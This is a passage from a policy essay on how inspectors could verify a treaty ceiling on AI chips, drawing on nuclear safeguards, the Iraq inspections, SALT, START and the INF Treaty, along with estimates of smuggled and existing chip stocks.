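An operator might claim that a requested chip had just left for another site. To counter this, Baker proposes requiring data centres to keep each chip for a minimum time after it arrives.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If N chips are on the register and a serious violation requires M of them, the number that inspectors must check to have a probability p of picking at least one missing chip is

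**n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M ÷ N).**

Baker deliberately assumed a very large stock of 2.5 billion chips. The table compares this with the January 2026 stock of 15 million H100-equivalents, and with the 45 million there would be if the stock tripled in 2026, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025. The table treats each chip as one H100-equivalent and sets p at 90 percent.

| Missing chips | What they could do | Checks, 15 million chips | Checks, 45 million chips | Checks, 2.5 billion chips |
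|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 145 days | 340 | 1,000 | 58,000 |
| 40,000 | The same in a year | 860 | 2,600 | 144,000 |
| 10,000 | The same in four years | 3,500 | 10,400 | 576,000 |
| 79 | 10^24 FLOP in a year | 437,000 | 1.3 million | 73 million |

Baker roughly estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year when they take inventories. Checking today's chip stock would take far less work, except in the last row. Even monthly rounds of 2,600 checks would total only 31,000 a year. Baker assumes each check puts 100 chips out of use for a day, so those rounds would take about 0.02 percent of the world's AI computing offline. He assumes a nuclear plant loses two days of production a year to inspections, or about 0.5 percent.

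If a cap is so strict that 79 missing chips matter, as in the last row, sampling no longer saves much work. Inspectors would then need automatic checks or seals on whole racks.

None of these calculations cover chips that nobody registered, because random checks can only reveal that a registered chip is missing from the data centre.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that checking declared material can miss undeclared work. Before 1991, the IAEA regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it where it should be. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret enrichment programme. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors had been visiting all along. In June 1991, a team photographed trucks carrying away calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines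 that separate uranium isotopes.

The inspectors' job was to check declared material, so they hadn't been careless. They had a right to ask for special inspections elsewhere, but Baker found that in practice they first needed credible evidence of a violation, which is hard to get without an inspection. Good inspections at declared sites push a state that is determined to cheat towards undeclared ones. Baker found no case of a state trying to take a bomb's worth of material from a safeguarded site. Iraq planned to after it invaded Kuwait, but gave up when bombing destroyed other equipment it needed.

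The response was the Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997. States that adopt it report much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and give inspectors access to more places at short notice, usually 24 hours. It also makes it politically much easier to request a visit to a suspicious site.

Inspectors still have to know where to look. Baker reviewed the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special post-war powers. Its ordinary procedures were not the main source of information in any of the four, although the Additional Protocol was mostly not in force there.

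This lesson holds fully for AI chips. A hardware ceiling needs a right to inspect undeclared sites from its first day, because a party that hides chips will hide them outside the declared data centres. Scher and colleagues propose challenge inspections modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. They would also send inspectors into aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use as much electricity as large data centres, to check that nobody has converted them into data centres.

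### Chips sold before an agreement

The problem is more urgent for chips than it was for uranium, because millions of chips have been sold without any international register. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is much easier than finding those already sold. Smuggled chips are the hardest to find, since they often lack the sales and financial records that investigators would use to trace them.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, against American export rules. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting cover nearly 300,000 of these.

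Trade statistics support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $31,000 per H100, the difference would pay for about 100,000 chips, or fewer after counting the cost of the rest of each server. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

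Somebody who gathered 660,000 H100-equivalents at one site could finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 22 days. However, many of the chips hidden from American customs officers are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, where Chinese officials could find and register them. The difficulty would be convincing Washington that the list was complete. Owners would also need an amnesty, since registering a smuggled chip would otherwise amount to a confession. Scher and colleagues suggest compensating people who hand in their chips, including broken ones that somebody might repair.

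The concentration of chips makes a limit easier to monitor. Barnett notes that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. That figure measures ownership, not the size of sites, but the records of these five American companies would cover most of the world's stock.

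Tracking a high percentage of chips can still leave too many unaccounted for, since even 1 percent of the world's stock could finish the same training run within months. Scher and colleagues therefore reject plans that would track only new chips and rely on the old ones becoming a smaller share of the total.

Their plan registers the largest clusters first. The last column uses their own, faster assumption about chip speed.

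| Clusters above this many H100-equivalents | Deadline for registration | Time such a cluster needs for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Two years | Two years |

Each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could complete the largest permitted run, which is a sensible way to set priorities. Inspectors may already know about the biggest sites, but expecting them to find every cluster of 1,000 chips in ten days looks very optimistic, since Scher and colleagues are themselves unsure how easy such clusters are to find. The two-year deadline is also hard to reconcile with the draft treaty's text, which gives states 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 chips.

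### A fixed number of chips

A nuclear ceiling can stay at the same number for years, but only if it limits the right thing. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads. The United States replaced single-warhead missiles with the Minuteman III, which carried three, and the Soviet Union built its own multiple-warhead missiles. Both sides added thousands of warheads under this freeze in the 1970s. START I corrected this by limiting warheads as well.

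A ceiling on the number of chips would repeat the mistake of SALT I, and do so faster, because the computing power of each chip is rising quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the American company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026. That was 65 percent more chips than in the previous quarter, but their combined computing power had doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The average chip therefore had the computing power of 2.5 H100s, up from about 2.1.

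Suppose a treaty allows a country 40,000 chips, and all of them are H100s. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes them a year. If the country replaces every H100 with one of the newer chips, as the treaty allows, the run takes 145 days. If training algorithms also become three times as efficient during that year, training an equally capable model takes 48 days with the same number of chips. To restore the original breakout time of a year, the treaty would have to lower the limit to about 5,300 chips.

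The ceiling should therefore limit computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes one way to convert chips into H100-equivalents, by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. This is good enough for estimates, but a treaty would give designers a reason to exploit the definition. A chip that was slow on 8-bit numbers but very fast on 4-bit ones would count for little and might still be useful. Memory speed matters too, as Nvidia's export-compliant H20 shows. Negotiators could agree on a formula that combines several of these measures, and it wouldn't have to be perfect. START I counted many bombers as one warhead each, although they could carry far more.

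Better units are not enough, because the ceiling also has to fall as algorithms improve, and so does the size of cluster that may go unmonitored. Scher and colleagues calculate that this cluster limit would have to shrink about threefold each year to give the same protection, so a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would drop to five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. This is one of their main reasons for wanting to restrict research.

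Their draft lets the head of the technical body lower the cluster limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it there. START I didn't need such a procedure because its limits didn't lose their meaning within months. An AI ceiling can't stay at one agreed number as an arsenal ceiling can, so each party would have to accept repeated cuts to its own hardware.

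### Limits on production

The INF Treaty banned producing the missiles it eliminated as well as possessing them. It allowed American and Soviet inspectors to monitor the gates of former missile factories for up to thirteen years. The inspectors weighed vehicles large enough to carry a missile and X-rayed some of them.

Production limits matter even more for chips than for missiles, because factories can replace or enlarge the stock so quickly. Broadcom's deliveries in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about 22,000 H100-equivalents a day. At that rate, a country could double a permitted fleet of 40,000 in less than two days. Missiles accumulate far more slowly. According to Baker, the United States did not publicly accuse Russia of breaking the INF Treaty until about five years after work on the missile began, and five years after that, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100. Late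 discovery was tolerable in that case, but governments might have only weeks to discover secret chip production.

Chips also wear out or become obsolete, which gives a production limit some power over the existing stock. In the long run,

**stock = annual production × average working life.**

If factories make a million H100-equivalents a year and each lasts five years, the stock settles at 5 million. Plutonium lasts far longer, with a half-life of 24,000 years. Tritium, a gas that increases the yield of many warheads, is a closer nuclear comparison because its half-life is 12.3 years. In 1988 a group of American scientists proposed that the superpowers stop making tritium, so that its decay would force them to reduce their arsenals.

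However, chips may last longer than the market suggests. Scher and colleagues say that the typical life cycle is only a few years. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that by January 2026 the H100 brought in less than 10 percent of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the newer B300 brought in most of it. But revenue reflects sales, not how long customers keep their chips, and they would keep old chips longer if a treaty stopped them from buying better ones.

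The interruptions Meta reported while training Llama 3 give a rough lower limit on how many chips would keep working if production stopped. Even if every interruption had destroyed a chip, which is far too pessimistic, the loss would be 17 percent a year, and nearly 40 percent of the chips would still work after five years. Most of today's chips are also young, because the stock tripled in 2025. A halt in production would stop growth at once, but the existing chips would take many years to wear out, so a treaty meant to reach a low ceiling soon would also have to retire working chips.

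The draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't stop production altogether. Its main rules are:

- Factories may keep making AI chips if inspectors can track every chip from fabrication to a declared data centre. Production stops wherever they can't.
- The Executive Council may limit the number of chips made each year, with room to replace old ones and expand modestly for approved uses.
- Parties can normally sell chips to each other, but the sale of machines for making chips requires the consensus of the council.
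- Countries outside the agreement normally get neither chips nor machines.

The stricter rule for machines makes sense because a chip adds to a country's computing power for some years, while a factory adds more chips every year. Without this rule, a country could join the agreement, build up its industry and then leave. The rule against outsiders also gives them a reason to join.

Checking a chip factory would be harder than checking a missile factory. Moving a missile takes a large vehicle, while one or two people can carry a standard box of 25 silicon wafers, each holding roughly 60 H100 processors. Inspectors at the gate could easily miss such a box. But the processors are useless for AI until another plant packages them with high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues therefore want to monitor memory production, packaging, testing and server assembly too, which would give inspectors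 several chances to notice a missing box.

These extra checkpoints make the case for production limits stronger for chips than it was for nuclear weapons. Warheads made decades ago still threaten cities, but a chip fleet that nobody can enlarge becomes less of a threat over time relative to the world's other computing power, unless algorithms improve faster than the chips go out of service.

### Are chips harder to account for than uranium?

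Baker hopes that checking AI hardware could become as manageable as nuclear inspection, but he considers only industrial-scale training on specialised chips and leaves aside whether states would want a treaty on AI hardware. He also expects states to tolerate less inspection than in nuclear arms control as long as AI security remains a low priority.

Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda are more sceptical in their September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which the Azerbaijani outlet Minval published in Russian translation. They argue that inspectors can track nuclear material far better than they can track the components of AI. States built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, but private companies build AI for profit, faster than governments can regulate it. AI is also spreading through nearly every part of the economy, while nuclear technology has relatively few uses.

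LaRoche and Panda are right that nobody can count weights and algorithms, but a hardware ceiling doesn't require counting them. New chips are in one respect easier to account for than uranium. An enrichment plant handles gas and powder, so inspectors' measurements always have a margin of error, as they found in South Africa. A chip is a single object with a serial number, so nobody can divert a small part of it. LaRoche and Panda's argument applies much better to the chips already sold, because nobody has recorded their locations in one place.

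Private ownership makes it harder to limit chips than to count them. Safeguards already cover commercial nuclear plants, and chip makers already keep sales records for billing. A register would therefore cost them little. A production limit would cut directly into their revenue and disrupt customers who have planned businesses around getting chips. Chip makers would have strong reason to oppose such a limit, even though it is the arsenal lesson that transfers best to AI hardware.

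The essay's historical argument is harder to answer. LaRoche and Panda point out that superpower pressure often did more than any inspection agency to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their early programmes under intense American pressure, which combined promises of protection with threats to withdraw military support. The non-proliferation system couldn't stop India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which were determined to go ahead. A ceiling on AI hardware would have to bind the United States and China, and no stronger power could force either of them to comply.

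This doesn't refute Baker, who asked whether inspectors could detect a violation, not whether anyone would act on it. Panda and McKeon make a similar distinction when they write that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, though technology has also limited it. No stronger power enforced the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow either. Each side complied because it valued the other's restraint and could rebuild its own forces if that restraint ended.

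LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. For hardware, the two tasks overlap. A government that registers the chips on its territory can use the register to enforce its own laws and later show it to a rival. Each year without a register adds millions of chips that someone will have to trace later.
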